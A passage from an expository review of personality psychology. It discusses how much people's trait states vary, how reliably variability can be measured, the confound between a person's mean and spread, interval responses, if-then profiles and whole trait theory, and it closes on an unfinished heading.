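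Because two methods scored the posts, we can check how far below that limit the true value may be. If both methods measured neuroticism well, for example, posts that scored high by one should score high by the other. The two methods' scores on the same scale correlated at only .06 on average and never above .12. With the invented shares of 25, 45 and 30, the correlation would have been .70.

A second problem is that the correlation is even lower than the ICCs. Scores for one post by the two methods share the author's trait and state, whereas scores for two posts by one author share only the trait. Scores for the same post should therefore agree at least as well as scores for different posts, but in Chameleon they agree much less. Much of the 26 to 28 per cent that looks like trait must be something that only one method detects, such as a user's favourite words. One method could still be good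 and the other nearly useless, but these correlations can't show which.

Harry and colleagues give more weight to a different comparison. For each post, they correlated its 26 SEANCE scores with its 26 LangExtract scores, and the average correlation was .71. They infer that the methods capture the same qualities but are calibrated differently. But calibration can't explain the low figure, because adding a point to every score or doubling every score leaves a correlation unchanged. The high figure could also arise even if the methods disagreed entirely about which posts are more benevolent. If GPT-4o gives almost every post a high score for benevolence and a low one for gambling, any two profiles will look alike.

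They also offer three reasons to think the within-person variance isn't noise. The ICCs hardly differ across the 26 scales or between the two methods, and scores vary between forums in ways that earlier research would predict. The similarity across scales is weak evidence, since a constant amount of noise in every scale would also produce it. With 1,667 users and three posts each, estimates of a single true ICC would vary by about .016 from chance alone, which is close to the .02 by which the 26 ICCs varied. The similarity between methods is also weak evidence, because GPT-4o filled in the same questionnaires in both.

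Predictable differences between forums would be better evidence that some of the variation is real, since random error wouldn't make posts in a support forum for depression look sadder than posts about personal finance, but they wouldn't show how much of it is real. When Harry and colleagues subtracted each forum's average from its posts, the mean ICC fell from .273 to .266. If differences between forums explained much of the change within users, removing them would probably have raised the ICC. Chameleon therefore doesn't settle how much people really change, and the managers' reports are better evidence of that.

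### Relations between people and within a person

So far this section has described the distribution of each state separately. But Ruth's states also vary together, and she may be kinder when she is talkative or more careful when she is worried. Psychologists may not be able to learn these links by comparing people. Anxious people could be less conscientious than calm people even if no one becomes less conscientious when anxious.

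An example with two invented managers shows why the inference is invalid. Carla rates her tension at 1 and her effort at 5 on a quiet day, and at 2 and 6 before a deadline. Aidan rates his tension at 4 and his effort at 2 on a quiet day, and at 5 and 3 before a deadline. Aidan is tenser than Carla on average and works less hard, so across people higher tension goes with less effort, even though each of them works harder when tenser.

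Beckmann and colleagues found this reversal in their managers. Across people, neuroticism and conscientiousness correlated at −.45 on an ordinary questionnaire and at −.26 in the managers' averaged states. Within persons, the correlation was positive, at .11. The last two correlations came from the same reports, so different questions can't explain the change of sign.

A correlation of .11 is small and explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in a manager's conscientiousness. The correlation also varied widely between managers. For about two thirds of them it lay between −.15 and .37, and for 28 per cent it was negative, so some managers did work less conscientiously when they were upset. The .11 itself matters less than the absence of the clear negative relation that one would expect from the questionnaires.

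The study can't establish why tension and effort rose together. Deadlines may cause both, anxiety may make people concentrate, or hard, systematic work may be unpleasant. The managers also answered only about half the prompts, and they may have ignored the device when they were most stressed, which is when effort would be most likely to collapse. Even so, a company could be misled if it reads the −.45 as a fact about each employee. Hiring calmer people might bring in more conscientious ones, but calming the current staff wouldn't necessarily make them more conscientious.

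In *Toward a unified framework for the study of between-person and within-person structures*, Voelkle, Brose and colleagues (2014) give two conditions under which it would be safe to infer from a group to one person: the same process must generate everyone's states, and that process must not change over time. They use the example of anxiety, with reported nervousness, trembling and sweating as its signs. Trembling is no longer a sign of anxiety in a patient with Parkinson's disease, and neither is sweating on a hot day. In either case, the signs would correlate differently within one person than across a group.

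Voelkle and colleagues think that psychological data almost never meet both conditions, but that studies of differences between people can still help researchers understand one person. If researchers can identify what makes the relations across people differ from those within a person, such as an illness or a seasonal trend, they can control for it and test whether the remaining relations agree. Some relations agree without such controls. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Fleeson and two co-authors in which extraversion went with positive feelings both across people and within them, although the strength of the link differed from person to person.

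The Big Five came from studying how people differ from one another, so they may not be the dimensions along which any one person changes. Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf tested this in 1998 by having 22 students complete a Big Five measure every day for 90 days. Averaged over the students, the ratings rose and fell together in roughly the familiar five groups, but the match was rather weak for individual students. Borkenau and Ostendorf warned that patterns estimated from one person's ratings may be too unreliable to match well, so the result doesn't prove that each student had a different structure. Still, a researcher who plots a separate distribution for each of the five traits has assumed that those traits are the right ones for that person.

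## Is variability a characteristic of its own?

Leo's extraversion ratings spread almost four times as widely around their mean as Ruth's do. This difference is worth recording only if it lasts beyond the days sampled, adds information that the mean does not, and can be measured separately from the mean, which is difficult on a scale that stops at 1 and 7. If spread doesn't meet all three conditions, an averaged state describes people just as well and takes far fewer prompts to estimate.

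### Stability over weeks and years

To test whether variability is stable, researchers calculate each person's standard deviation from two separate sets of occasions and correlate the results across people. A split-half test takes both sets from the same period, such as the odd and even days of one study. A retest takes them from different periods, so its correlation also falls if people change in the meantime. Moskowitz and Zuroff note in *Flux, Pulse, and Spin* that retests typically give lower correlations for variability than split-half tests.

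Variability in emotion has high split-half reliability. *Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability at High Levels* (Wenzel, Ringwald and colleagues, 2024) pooled 14 studies in which 2,389 people reported how they felt in daily life 174,423 times. Standard deviations from odd and even days had a reliability of about .84, compared with .97 or .98 for means. *The Shape of Emotion Regulation* (Blanke, Kalokerinos and colleagues) cites comparable figures from Fleeson's 2001 studies of Big Five states, where the correlations were .55 to .85 for standard deviations and .87 to .97 for means.

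Blanke and colleagues followed 153 German adults, aged 38 to 61, for two three-week periods about a year apart. Six times on each sampling day, participants received a smartphone prompt to report how they had handled their most unpleasant feelings since the previous prompt. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated five strategies, such as accepting the feelings or being unable to stop thinking about them. Each person completed about 70 reports in each period.

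| | Standard deviations | Means |
|---|---|---|
| One week with another, range | .42 to .80 | .67 to .95 |
| One week with another, average | .63 | .86 |
| One year with the next, range | .64 to .71 | .68 to .78 |
| One year with the next, average | .68 | .72 |

People's spreads agreed better across a year than across some pairs of weeks, probably because the yearly figures use about 70 reports per person in each period and the weekly figures only about 23. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average weekly correlation of .63 for spreads implies a reliability of about .84 for three weeks of reports, and the .86 for means implies about .95. Dividing the average one-year correlations by these reliabilities gives roughly .8 for both. This crude calculation suggests that people's spreads changed no more over the year than their means did, and that having few reports caused much of the apparent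 instability in spreads.

Blanke and colleagues also removed the part of each standard deviation that they could predict from the person's mean. The one-year correlations for the remainder were just as high, so the standard deviations weren't stable merely because the means were.

The study's result is hard to apply to personality because participants who had felt nothing unpleasant since the last prompt had to enter 0 for every strategy. Someone with a stressful job and quiet evenings would jump between 0 and 5 on all five scales, even if they dealt with stress consistently. This may help explain why people who varied a lot in one strategy also tended to vary in the others, with correlations between .40 and .79. Lasting differences in how often people face stress could also account for some of the stability.

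Wenzel and colleagues report higher one-year figures for emotion in the two studies that ran long enough, with .71 to .79 for standard deviations and .83 to .85 for means. However, they applied the Spearman-Brown correction, which estimates the reliability of a whole test from the agreement between its halves. Two complete periods a year apart aren't halves of one test, so the correction overstates stability. Without it, the figures are about .55 to .65 for standard deviations and .71 to .74 for means.

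*The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, by Shryock, Condon and Weston, examines how many reports per person are needed to measure these two quantities reliably. It uses two studies that collected frequent reports of people's emotions in short bursts. Means needed an average of 14 reports per person to correlate at .50 across a year, while standard deviations needed 42. For many of the emotion items, the correlation for standard deviations never reached .50, even with every report available. Shryock and colleagues conclude that typical studies may not capture stable differences in spread. Even a correlation of .50 is modest, since someone in the more variable half of a group one year would have about a 67 per cent chance of being in that half the next.

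Moskowitz and Zuroff studied social behaviour, which is closer to what most people mean by personality. For 20 days, 117 working adults filled in a form soon after each significant interaction of at least five minutes, recording how dominant, submissive, agreeable and quarrelsome they had been. Each person completed about 125 forms. Moskowitz and Zuroff call the standard deviation of any one behaviour its "flux". They also measured how much each person switched between kinds of behaviour ("spin") and how much the intensity of the behaviour varied ("pulse").

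A latent state-trait analysis then separated lasting differences from passing ones and from error. Flux was highly stable for submissive, agreeable and quarrelsome behaviour. It was less stable for dominant behaviour, where it also depended on people's social surroundings. Pulse and spin were moderately to highly stable.

### Why spread needs more occasions than a mean

Shryock and colleagues needed three times as many reports to estimate a standard deviation as to estimate a mean. A simple calculation gives a similar ratio for a hypothetical group in which the typical person's states have a standard deviation of 1.2. Across people in this group, long-run means have a standard deviation of 0.7, and long-run spreads have a standard deviation of 0.25.

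With n independent occasions, the error in a person's mean has a variance of 1.2²/n. If the states follow a bell curve, the error in that person's standard deviation has a variance of about 1.2²/2n, which is half as large. With 35 occasions, the typical error is 0.20 for the mean and 0.14 for the standard deviation, so it is the spread that researchers can pin down more closely. But they want to tell people apart, and people differ much less in their spreads than in their means. Reliability is the variance of the true differences divided by that variance plus the variance of the errors. For 35 occasions this gives

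mean: 0.49 / (0.49 + 1.44/35) = .92

standard deviation: 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 1.44/70) = .75

| Independent occasions | Reliability of means | Reliability of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | .77 | .46 |
| 35 | .92 | .75 |
| 70 | .96 | .86 |
| 140 | .98 | .92 |

In this group, a researcher needs about four times as many occasions to measure spread as reliably as the mean. Real data are often less favourable. Rare extreme ratings have a large effect on a standard deviation, so it is less reliable when the distribution has long tails. With a kurtosis of 4, as in Gundogdu and colleagues' pooled reports of agreeableness and conscientiousness, the reliability of .75 would fall to about .67. Closely spaced occasions would lower it further.

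Measuring people on more occasions doesn't remove every error. Someone who taps numbers at random will have a mean of about 4 and a standard deviation of about 2, and will get the same results next year if they still answer at random. A stable spread may therefore reflect how a person answers rather than how they behave. The same is true of a stable mean, but careless answering is a particular problem for spread because it makes an unvarying person look variable.

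### Spread near the ends of the scale

A person whose average is close to the top of the scale can't vary much. If Maya's mean is 7 on a 7-point scale, every rating must be a 7 and her standard deviation must be 0. For any other mean, the largest possible spread comes from a person who uses only the two ends. Suppose a share p of the ratings are 7 and the rest are 1. The mean M is then 1 + 6p and the variance is 36p(1 − p), which equals (M − 1)(7 − M). The largest possible standard deviation is therefore

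√((M − 1)(7 − M)).

On a scale from 1 to 7, the largest possible standard deviation depends on the mean. At a mean of 4, it is 3.0, which requires half the ratings to be 1 and half to be 7. At a mean of 6.5, it is only 1.66, which requires one rating in twelve to be 1 and the rest to be 7. The limit is highest in the middle of the scale and falls to zero at each end.

Psychologists call the result a confound between mean and spread, because an apparent finding about one may really be about the other. The direction of the relationship depends on where people's averages lie on the scale. Most people report little anger, so those with higher average anger have more room to vary and tend to have larger standard deviations, whereas people with higher average kindness have less room to vary because most people already report a good deal of it.

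In *Sidelining the Mean*, Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation were strongly confounded in very different kinds of data. On a dating site, where 135,359 people rated possible partners from 1 to 10, users' means and standard deviations correlated at −.52. In a smartphone study that counted how many positive emotions people felt at a given moment, the correlation was .66.

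They also simulated what happens when researchers ignore the problem. Each simulated data set contained 50 people with 50 ratings each, and an outcome such as depression that depended on people's means but not on their spreads. A test of the standard deviation alone should have given a false positive in about 5 per cent of the data sets. The actual rate ranged from 4 to 76 per cent, depending on how the means and spreads were distributed. Adding the mean to the analysis brought the rate to between 4 and 6 per cent.

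### Correcting for the mean

The usual remedy is a regression that includes both the mean and the standard deviation, to estimate what spread predicts beyond the mean. This works poorly when the two are closely related. A correlation of .82, which Mestdagh and colleagues found for one of the feelings they examined, triples the variance of the estimated effect of spread. A plain regression also assumes a straight-line relationship, but the limit on spread rises and then falls as the mean increases.

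Mestdagh and colleagues propose dividing each person's standard deviation by the largest one possible at that person's mean. This relative index runs from 0, for someone who never varies, to 1, for someone who uses only the two ends of the scale. Ruth's index is about .21 and Leo's is about .79. The same standard deviation of 0.8 gives an index of .27 at a mean of 4 and .48 at a mean of 6.5.

This correction assumes that a one-point change means more near the end of a scale than in the middle. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who alternates between 0 and 1 has the same standard deviation as one who alternates between 50 and 51, but a relative index about seven times as high. Mestdagh and colleagues defend this by arguing that going from none of a feeling to a little seems a bigger change than going from 50 to 51. That is plausible for despair but less obvious for talkativeness.

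In their own data, from a study that asked 95 people ten times a day for a week about 20 thoughts and feelings, the index reduced the average size of the correlation between mean and spread from .49 to .12. It is less reliable near the ends of the scale, where the divisor is small and one accidental response can change the result greatly. Mestdagh and colleagues recommend giving people with extreme means less weight, and they have to leave out anyone whose mean is exactly at either end. The index also assumes that everyone uses the whole scale, so its ceiling is too high for a cautious respondent who never goes above 6.

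Wenzel and colleagues advise against using the index. They cite earlier work by Wenzel and Thomas Kubiak in which it failed to remove the confound in about half of the data sets and reversed it in about a third. They also object that the index gives extra weight to tiny changes near the end of the scale, with no psychological theory to justify it.

Other methods estimate mean and spread together. One treats the scale as a compressed version of an unlimited one. It converts a rating x between 0 and 100 into log(x / (100 − x)), so that a move from 98 to 99 counts for about 18 times as much as a move from 50 to 51. It then finds the mean and standard deviation that best fit each person's converted ratings. Another method treats the highest rating as "this much or more", just as a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms shows 150 for anyone heavier. In both methods, the ends of the scale no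 longer limit the estimated spread. But the new means aren't comparable with ordinary averages, and people near the ends can get extreme values. When Mestdagh and colleagues tried the first method on ratings of self-esteem, three people's values were so extreme that they raised the correlation between mean and spread from −.03 to .77.

Wenzel and colleagues use a location-scale model, which estimates every person's mean and variance at the same time. Its main advantage is that it accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates. A standard deviation from ten reports is much less certain than one from seventy, but a researcher who calculates the standard deviations first and analyses them afterwards treats both as exact. The model doesn't remove the arch, so Wenzel and colleagues also control for the mean and its square.

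### Neuroticism and emotional variability

The choice of correction has mattered most in a dispute about neuroticism. Neurotic people feel worse on average, and psychologists had also believed that their feelings go up and down more. As Wenzel and colleagues recount, Elise Kalokerinos and colleagues (2020) pooled eleven data sets and found that neuroticism correlated at .28 with the standard deviation of negative emotion. When they used the relative index instead, the correlation dropped to .05, not significantly different from zero. On this evidence, neurotic people's negative emotions vary more mainly because they are stronger, so their ratings are further from the bottom of the scale, where most people's ratings cluster.

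Wenzel and colleagues reply that negative emotion is the wrong thing to measure. In their 14 data sets, seven of which Kalokerinos and colleagues had also used, negative emotion averaged only 15 on a scale from 0 to 100. Its mean and spread were so closely tied (a standardised coefficient of .75) that they were bound to be hard to separate. Wenzel and colleagues prefer to measure what they call affect balance, the strength of a person's positive feelings minus the strength of their negative ones. Its values lie further from the ends of the scale, and the coefficient linking its mean and spread was −.32.

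After controlling for the mean and its square, Wenzel and colleagues found that neuroticism predicted the variability of affect balance with a coefficient of .18. The coefficient was .07 for negative emotion and .12 for positive emotion. The two teams corrected for the mean in different ways but obtained nearly the same result for negative emotion, .05 and .07. Both values are very small, which matters more than whether either differs from zero.

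The figure of .18 is harder to interpret than it appears because the variability of a difference depends on how much its two parts vary and on how strongly they move in opposite directions. If a person's positive feelings have a standard deviation of 15 and their negative feelings one of 10, the balance has a standard deviation of 20.4 when the two correlate at −.3, and 23.1 when they correlate at −.7. Neurotic people could thus have a more variable balance partly because they seldom feel good and bad at once, which would be a real difference between people but would not mean that their emotions are more changeable.

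Wenzel and colleagues also looked at when moods changed. People high in neuroticism had larger swings than others after moments when they felt better than usual, and smaller swings after moments when they felt worse, so their good moods were less stable and their bad moods lasted longer. A single standard deviation per person combines these opposite patterns, and would not show the difference if they canceled out.

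### What spread predicts beyond the mean

Even a stable, well-measured spread is of little use if the mean already predicts everything the spread does. Mestdagh and colleagues tested this with depression, using the self-esteem ratings of their 95 participants. People whose self-esteem varied more were more depressed, and the standard deviation was a clearly significant predictor on its own. But average self-esteem alone accounted for about 36 per cent of the differences in depression. Adding the standard deviation raised this to 37 per cent, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Adding the relative index instead raised it to 40 per cent, a significant increase (p = .014).

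That is weak evidence for a separate effect of spread. Self-esteem was one of 20 variables that Mestdagh and colleagues chose to illustrate their method, and even if none of the 20 had a real effect, one p-value this low would be unsurprising. The result also depended on the correction, so a researcher could have found an analysis to support whichever conclusion they preferred.

Their second test concerned borderline personality disorder, which psychiatrists diagnose partly by unstable emotion. Researchers had prompted 34 inpatients and 30 healthy people ten times a day for eight days. The patients' negative emotions had much larger standard deviations than those of the healthy group. When the analysis included the mean, the differences were close to the .05 significance threshold, with p-values of .046 for feeling depressed and .057 for negative emotion in general. With the relative index,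 they were no longer significant, with p-values of .73 and .19. Mestdagh and colleagues suggest that if others replicate this finding, it may have consequences for the diagnostic criteria.

With 64 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Clinicians who call a patient unstable may also mean something that a standard deviation doesn't measure. Suppose one person's mood ratings are 1, 1, 1, 1, 7, 7, 7, 7 and another's are 1, 7, 1, 7, 1, 7, 1, 7. Both sets have the same mean and standard deviation, but the first person's mood changes once and the second person's changes seven times. A measure based on the differences between successive ratings would distinguish them.

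In the larger data sets that Wenzel and colleagues analysed, variability added a little to what the mean explained. People's average affect balance accounted for 15.4 per cent of the differences in neuroticism, and the average and variability together accounted for 17.4 per cent. With 2,389 people, that two-point increase is probably not due to chance, but it would hardly help a psychologist judge any one person.

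A wide spread could be good or bad for someone. Moskowitz and Zuroff distinguish flexibility, where a person adjusts well to changing company, from lability, where behaviour varies because the person can't control it. They expected flexibility to go with extraversion and lability with neuroticism, and their results gave some support to both predictions. More extraverted people varied more in how agreeable they were, while more neurotic people varied more in submissive behaviour and had higher spin and pulse. More agreeable people had lower spin and varied less in how quarrelsome they were.

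If these results hold up, a single score for "variability" would combine different characteristics. A good host who is warmer to a shy guest than to a boisterous one could have the same standard deviation as someone whose warmth depends on how much they have slept. Blanke and colleagues make a related point about handling emotions. Their earlier work used four experience-sampling studies and found that people who varied their strategies more had slightly less negative emotion. They take the small size of this association as a sign that variability and flexibility may not be the same thing.

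### Asking for a range

Measuring variability by experience sampling takes a lot of effort for something that predicts so little, so some psychologists have looked for a shortcut. On an ordinary questionnaire, Leo has to choose one number for how sociable he is. With an interval response, he sets a lower and an upper limit by moving two handles on a slider. If he sets them at 40 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, the midpoint of 65 stands for his typical level and the width of 50 for how much he varies. A two-week experience sampling study with five prompts a day would need 70 prompts to collect the same two numbers.

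The width of an interval is also limited near the ends of the scale. An interval centred on 95 can't be wider than 10, while one centred on 50 can be as wide as 100. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* (Kloft, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by treating each answer as dividing the scale into the parts below, inside and above the interval. For Leo, these are 40, 50 and 10 per cent of the scale. The model assumes that agreement with the item enlarges the part below, disagreement enlarges the part above, and variability enlarges the middle. It estimates a location and a width from a person's answers to many items, and neither value limits the other.

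Kloft, Snijder and Heck (2024), in *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses*, tested whether the width of an interval response measures variability in a trait. They asked 224 people to describe their extraversion and conscientiousness over the past year, using single sliders for half of the adjectives and double sliders for the rest, and asked them again six to eight weeks later. The midpoints of the intervals correlated at .88 or more with the single-slider answers. The widths were also stable, correlating at .73 or more across the two sessions.

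But the widths for extraversion and conscientiousness correlated at .94 or more, so people who said their sociability varied widely usually said the same about their diligence. Some people may really be more variable than others in everything they do, a possibility that Kloft and colleagues trace to a 2006 paper by Baird, Le and Lucas. Experience-sampling data give this some support. In Wenzel and colleagues' studies, people with more variable positive emotions also tended to have more variable negative ones. But the correlation was .58, well below .94 even allowing for Kloft and colleagues' correction for measurement error. A simpler explanation is that some respondents like to draw wide intervals and others narrow ones, whatever the question. Kloft and colleagues conclude that the format may not be suitable for measuring variability in particular traits.

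Respondents may also disagree about what a range should include. Someone who was at 4 on 38 of 40 occasions, at 1 once and at 7 once has a standard deviation of about 0.7, close to Ruth's. That person could reasonably give a range of 1 to 7, or ignore the two exceptions and give 4 to 4. Kloft and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions simple, so they didn't settle which to choose. A direct test would compare the widths people draw with the standard deviations of their own momentary ratings, but Kloft and colleagues considered that too demanding before the format had passed less demanding tests.

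## Whole trait theory and reactions to situations

Greta and Samir, two hypothetical managers, each rate their own warmth on forty occasions at work, twenty with superiors and twenty with subordinates. Greta gives herself a 6 whenever she is with superiors and a 2 whenever she is with subordinates, while Samir does the reverse. Both record twenty 6s and twenty 2s, so their state distributions are identical, with a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 2 and no skewness. A trainee would much rather work for Samir, but someone who knew only the distributions would predict an even chance of a warm reception from either manager.

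The distributions also depend on whom the managers meet. Suppose both take over larger teams and now spend 36 of every 40 occasions with subordinates. Greta's mean falls to 2.4 and Samir's rises to 5.6, although each treats superiors and subordinates exactly as before. To describe either manager properly, a psychologist needs an if-then profile, a stable pattern of how a person behaves in each kind of situation.

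### Profiles of children at a summer camp

The best-known evidence for such profiles comes from a study that Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright published in 1994. Mischel, whose 1968 book had shaken confidence in broad traits, was arguing that people's inconsistency has a pattern. Observers followed children aged 7 to 13 through six weeks at a residential summer camp, for an average of 167 hours per child (Mischel and Shoda, 1995, *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*).

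In earlier studies, a situation usually meant a place or activity, such as a dining hall or a woodwork class. But a child can be both teased and praised in the same woodwork class. To learn which features of situations mattered to the children, the researchers asked campers and staff to describe particular children, and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers then chose five situations: a peer teases or threatens the child, an adult gives a warning, an adult imposes a time out, a peer makes a friendly approach, and an adult gives praise.

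For each situation, they worked out how often a child responded with a behaviour such as verbal aggression, and compared this with the rest of the camp. If the average child insults or threatens someone 20 per cent of the times they are teased, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a child who does so 40 per cent of the time scores +2 for teasing. The comparison is necessary because most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, and we learn nothing about one child from a pattern that everyone shares.

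A child's profile consists of five scores, one for each situation. To test whether profiles were stable, the researchers calculated each child's profile twice, from separate sets of encounters, and correlated the two across the five situations. This correlation depends only on how a child's scores differ between situations, not on the child's average score.

Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than other children after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive towards friendly peers and not especially aggressive after a warning. Profile stability was .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28. The averages across children are much better evidence than these individual figures, which mean little because they rest on only five situations. Even if profiles were pure noise, about one child in fifty would reach .89 and about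 one in five would reach .49.

| Behaviour | Average stability, all five situations | Average stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | .32 |

If children's departures from the camp norm were only noise, their average stability would be zero, but all four averages over five situations are significantly above zero. For aggression and compliance, the results for the three unpleasant situations also rule out the simpler explanation that children differ only in how they react to unpleasantness in general, because some children were reliably worse when teased than when warned, and others were reliably worse when warned.

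The correlations are moderate, partly because each version of a profile used only some of the encounters. A profile that combined both sets would have a reliability of about .64 for verbal aggression but only about .32 for prosocial talk, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Some of this stability may come from how others treated the child. An adult's "warning" could be a quiet word or a public scolding, and a boy whom one counsellor disliked might have received scoldings all summer. Comparing him with the camp norm doesn't remove that difference.

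Stable profiles also help to explain why correlations between situations stay low. Divide the variance in behaviour into P, from differences in people's general level, R, from their lasting reactions to particular situations, and E, from everything else. If P is .2, R is .2 and E is .6, single acts in two different situations correlate at .2, and two acts in the same kind of situation correlate at P + R, or .4. If a researcher averages each person's behaviour over hundreds of seminars and hundreds of parties, E almost disappears, but the two averages still correlate at only about P / (P + R), or .5. The larger R is, the lower this limit, so people with pronounced if-then profiles must look inconsistent by Mischel's original measure.

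Mischel and Shoda think that profiles also explain why people feel consistent. They reanalysed an earlier study in which observers had recorded how conscientiously 63 students at Carleton College behaved in the classroom, library, dormitory and other campus settings. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across these settings than the others. But their if-then profiles had an average stability near .5, while the other students' profiles had almost no stability. A student who always prepares for class and never tidies her room might call herself consistent. The finding is suggestive, but it comes from two small groups in data that researchers had already analysed for another purpose.

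### Reactions to cues

Five scores per child are manageable, but everyday life contains too many kinds of situation to give each one its own score. Researchers who use experience sampling therefore often estimate how strongly a person's state changes with some cue that varies from one occasion to the next, such as how many people are present. For each person, they fit the line

state = a + b × cue + e.

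The intercept a is the person's expected state when the cue is at zero. The slope b is the change in state for each one-point change in the cue, and e is whatever the cue leaves unexplained on that occasion. For the two managers, let the cue be +1 for a superior and −1 for a subordinate. Greta has an intercept of 4 and a slope of 2, while Samir has an intercept of 4 and a slope of −2. When each of them meets a superior, the line gives

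Greta: 4 + 2 × 1 = 6

Samir: 4 − 2 × 1 = 2.

A person's average and spread follow from this line and the situations the person meets. The average state is a + b × (average cue), and the variance of the states is b² × (variance of the cue) plus the variance of e. When the managers take over their larger teams, the average cue drops from 0 to −0.8, so Greta's mean falls to 4 − 1.6 = 2.4. The variance of the cue drops from 1 to 0.36, so both managers' standard deviations fall from 2 to 1.2. A psychologist who looked only at the distributions would conclude that both managers had become less variable.

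Fleeson found the same connection between slopes and spreads in his 2001 studies. The students whose extraversion varied most tended to react most strongly to cues that bear on extraversion, so their spread partly reflected a lasting way of responding. In further experience-sampling work, published in 2007, he examined psychological features of situations, such as how friendly the other people were. States rose and fell with these features, and people differed in how strongly they reacted.

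How much a slope improves a forecast depends on the size of the reaction. Take the hypothetical group whose states typically have a within-person standard deviation of 1.2. Suppose a person's extraversion rises by 0.4 for each extra point of friendliness in the company, and that friendliness has a standard deviation of 1.5. The cue then accounts for 0.36 of the within-person variance of 1.44, or a quarter. Someone who knew only the person's average would have a typical forecasting error of 1.2 points. Adding the slope and the cue would reduce this to about 1.04, which is a useful gain but leaves most of the uncertainty about the next act.

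Estimating slopes reliably also takes many occasions. If true slopes in this group have a standard deviation of 0.15 across people, 35 independent occasions measure them with a reliability of about .62, compared with .92 for means and .75 for standard deviations. Doubling the occasions raises the reliability for slopes to about .77. The slope can't be estimated at all for someone who meets only friendly people, because the cue never changes.

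Deciding what counts as the cue is harder. A participant who reports that the company was friendly may have met friendly people, or may have seen friendliness where others would not. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* calls the situations people actually encounter "contact" and their interpretations "construal". To keep contact nearly constant, the researchers had 189 people join six weekly online group discussions that followed a fixed protocol, with friendly topics in the early sessions and contentious ones later. They also sampled the daily lives of 1,596 people. In both studies, states varied with how participants perceived the situation, and the link was small to medium.

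The link appeared even when everyone met much the same situation, so the researchers conclude that it comes mainly from construal. Mood could explain part of the link, since a cheerful participant may rate both the company and her own behaviour more favourably. The researchers cite earlier work in which several such links weakened or disappeared after controlling for momentary feelings. In the daily-life study, some links grew, shrank or reversed depending on whom people were with, where they were and what they were doing. One slope per cue can therefore be too simple, because a person may react differently to sociable company at home and at work.

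### The five points of whole trait theory

Slopes describe how a person reacts without explaining why. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole Trait Theory*, try to supply the explanation while keeping the Big Five as the description. Their theory has five main points:

1. The descriptive side of a trait is a distribution of states.
2. Psychologists need to explain the Big Five as well as describe them.
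3. Adding an explanation gives a trait two parts, which are separate entities joined in one whole trait.
4. The explanatory part consists of social-cognitive mechanisms, meaning the ways people interpret situations, form expectations and pursue goals.
5. Psychologists should identify the mechanisms that produce Big Five states.

Fleeson and Jayawickreme treat the two parts as separate because people can match on one and differ on the other. Two accountants might have the same distribution of conscientiousness, though one checks every figure because she enjoys order and the other because he dreads blame. This difference in the explanatory part would show in their behavior if the firm stopped punishing mistakes. The descriptive part can also change while the explanatory part stays the same. Greta's distribution shifted when her team grew, even though she read people the same way as before.

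The parts still belong to one trait because the mechanisms produce the states. In Fleeson and Jayawickreme's view, a full description of someone's conscientiousness includes both how often the person is conscientious and the goals and expectations that lead to that behaviour.

Fleeson and Jayawickreme propose several kinds of mechanism. Interpretive mechanisms determine what a person takes a situation to be, and motivational ones determine what the person wants from it. Temporal mechanisms cover daily rhythms and how one moment carries over into the next. Stability-inducing mechanisms pull people back towards their usual level. If acting out of character takes effort, as Gallagher suggests, that effort would be one such mechanism. Fleeson and Jayawickreme also allow for random influences, so they do not expect to explain every state.

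In *Whole trait theory: Does it work for virtue?*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme combine views from both sides of the old dispute. They claim that people have global traits that strongly predict how they act, but also that people respond readily to situations and often change the personality they show. They add that the supporting evidence has so far concerned ordinary traits rather than obvious virtues. Evidence about talkativeness may not apply to honesty, because people may value honesty in itself rather than adjust it to the occasion.

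### From a situation to an act

Greta's state of 6 with a superior might arise like this. Her director stops at her desk. She recognises that he will decide on her promotion, expects him to favour people he likes, and feels slightly nervous. These thoughts and feelings give her the goal of making a good impression. She knows from experience that asking about his family works, so she smiles and asks. When the device prompts her a few minutes later, she rates her warmth as 6. If the director laughed, she will probably do the same next time.

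Ten minutes later a trainee comes to the same desk with a question. Greta sees this as an interruption. Her goal is now to finish a report before noon, so she answers in four words without looking up. Samir might see the trainee as someone who needs help and the director as someone looking for faults. He could be just as able as Greta to smile and ask about families, but he would have different goals because he sees the two visitors differently.

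Fleeson now thinks of traits largely in these terms. ISSID's *Why Your Personality Is a Tool, Not a Cage*, an interview with him, describes people as constantly adjusting their behaviour to their goals and to what the situation demands. *Integrating whole trait theory and self‐determination theory* also treats traits as tools for pursuing goals. On this view, a person acts extraverted for an hour because it helps them, for example, to make friends at a party, and a person who is extraverted on average is someone who often has goals that extraversion serves.

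Kira McCabe and Fleeson tested this by asking people to report their states and what they were trying to achieve at the same time. Momentary goals accounted for much of the variation in extraversion and conscientiousness. This supports the theory more directly than a link between states and the number of people present, because goals are one of the mechanisms in the theory.

But goals and states can overlap in meaning. "I am trying to get to know people" is close to "I am being sociable", and a person who has just been talkative may infer that this was their goal. The size of an association between simultaneous reports therefore doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the goal caused. Measuring the goal before the behaviour, or assigning it, gives a much stronger test.

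### Can a distribution cause behaviour?

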